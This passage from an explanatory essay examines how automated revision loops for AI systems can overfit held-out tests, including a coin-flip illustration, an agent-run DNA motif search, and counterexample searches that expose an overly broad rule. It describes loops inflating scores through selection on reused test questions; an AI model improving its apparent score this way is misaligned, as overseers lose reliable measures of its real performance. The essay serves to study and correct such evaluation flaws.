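A held-out score is a fair estimate for a revision chosen without looking at the held-out questions. Using the score to help choose which revision to keep makes it too optimistic. The best of 20 useless revisions like the one above would appear to add about 6 points on average, but would add nothing on new questions.

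A loop can overfit a held-out set even if it never sees the questions and learns only whether each attempt passed. Suppose coin flips determine the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. Someone submits sheets of random guesses and learns only whether each sheet has more than 50 correct answers. About 46% of the sheets pass, and those that pass have 54.3% of their answers right on average. After about 106 submissions, 49 sheets have passed. If the person then answers each question with the majority answer from those 49 sheets, they will get about 73 right. Without feedback, the same method would get about 50 right on another 100 questions.

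Each pass reveals a little about the held-out answers, and the majority vote combines this information. The held-out set has in effect become training data, so this is narrow overfitting even if the final score comes from questions labeled "held out".

The run with the largest gain used the same 100 questions to accept four successive revisions. Nakajima acknowledges the problem and suggests a final test on questions that play no part in the loop. That test stays fair only if nobody uses its result to choose another revision. If someone does, the next final test will need new questions.

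#### Small tests in a longer search

*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) describes a loop in which an agent wrote a program to find short patterns in DNA where proteins bind. For each version, the agent stated a hypothesis, predicted a score, changed the code and ran a quick test on a few data sets. If the program passed, it went on to a fuller test, and the agent compared the result with its prediction.

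At first the fuller test used 12 artificial examples. After 236 versions and 49 runs in a row without an accepted improvement, Smith paused the search and concluded that the artificial examples were a poor guide to performance on real DNA. But another fault had been deleting detailed results before the agent could read them. The later search used real data, restored those results and changed the agent's instructions, so its success doesn't show how much the artificial test contributed to the early failure, which therefore can't be classified as either kind of gap.

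The later search used feedback from 15 real data sets, which could have led to overfitting, but there is little sign that it did. The final program's AUC was 0.039 higher than STREME's, a standard tool, across all 132 data sets, and 0.040 higher without those 15.

That comparison used shuffled DNA as the background, where an earlier version of the program scored 0.843 and the final version 0.842. When the background was real DNA from elsewhere in the genome, the earlier version scored 0.856 and the final version 0.896. Someone choosing between the two programs by the original test alone would have missed a large difference on the more realistic test.

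Smith also tested whether the agent's step-by-step reasoning caused the progress. Seven of ten versions of the loop did no better than drawing separate programs from the same model and keeping the best. If that is generally true, such loops improve mainly by selection, and their scores should be corrected for luck, just like the best score from any large number of attempts.

### Average gains and counterexamples

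The check on held-out accuracy has another weakness, which more questions of the same kind would not fix. In one of Nakajima's runs, an accepted revision corrected ten answers and broke two, an average gain of 8 points. One of the broken answers was to a question about how many times the user had worn a new pair of black shoes. Getting the right answer, six, required adding up several occasions.

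The benchmark labels this question a "knowledge update", and the revision told the model to use the latest value for all such questions. That works when someone asks for a current address but not when they ask for a total. The label is an insufficient partition because it merges questions that need different methods, and applying one rule to all of them caused the error. The rule helped more often than it did harm, so the error did not show in the average gain.

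A different kind of check would search for counterexamples, questions to which the rule applies but gives the wrong answer, and then look for a feature that separates them from the questions where it helps. Here the rule's precondition could change from "the question is a knowledge update" to "the question is a knowledge update and does not ask for a total", which splits the cell where the right answers differ. Nakajima proposes something similar, replacing broad written rules with code that checks for the relevant structure, but has not built or tested it.

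Murray and colleagues provide some evidence for both parts of this approach. Their search tool looks for inappropriate behaviour by combining features of prompts, such as a technical subject and a request for a yes-or-no answer. In each round, it generates roughly 360 prompts, scores the model's responses, and gives more weight to features that appeared in the worst cases. Adding true examples reduced the wrong rejections on the invention questions, which shows how a correction can then work.

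A search for counterexamples can find failures that don't show up in an average score. If one kind of question makes up 1% of the total, a random sample of 100 contains none of them 37% of the time. Even if the sample contains one, a single corrected answer elsewhere would cancel the loss in the average.

A deliberate search can't show how common a failure is, however. In the search for wrongful contradictions, 52% of the 75 prompts selected for Claude Haiku 4.5 produced one, but the tool had selected those prompts because they seemed likely to do so. Deciding whether a rule does more good than harm still requires a sample of ordinary questions.

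Narrowing a rule can also overfit. An exception for questions about black shoes would correct the known mistake without helping with any other total, just as splitting by serial code corrected the training scans without helping new patients. Checking whether the revised rule captures the right distinction requires testing it on new questions about other subjects, some asking for totals and some for current values.
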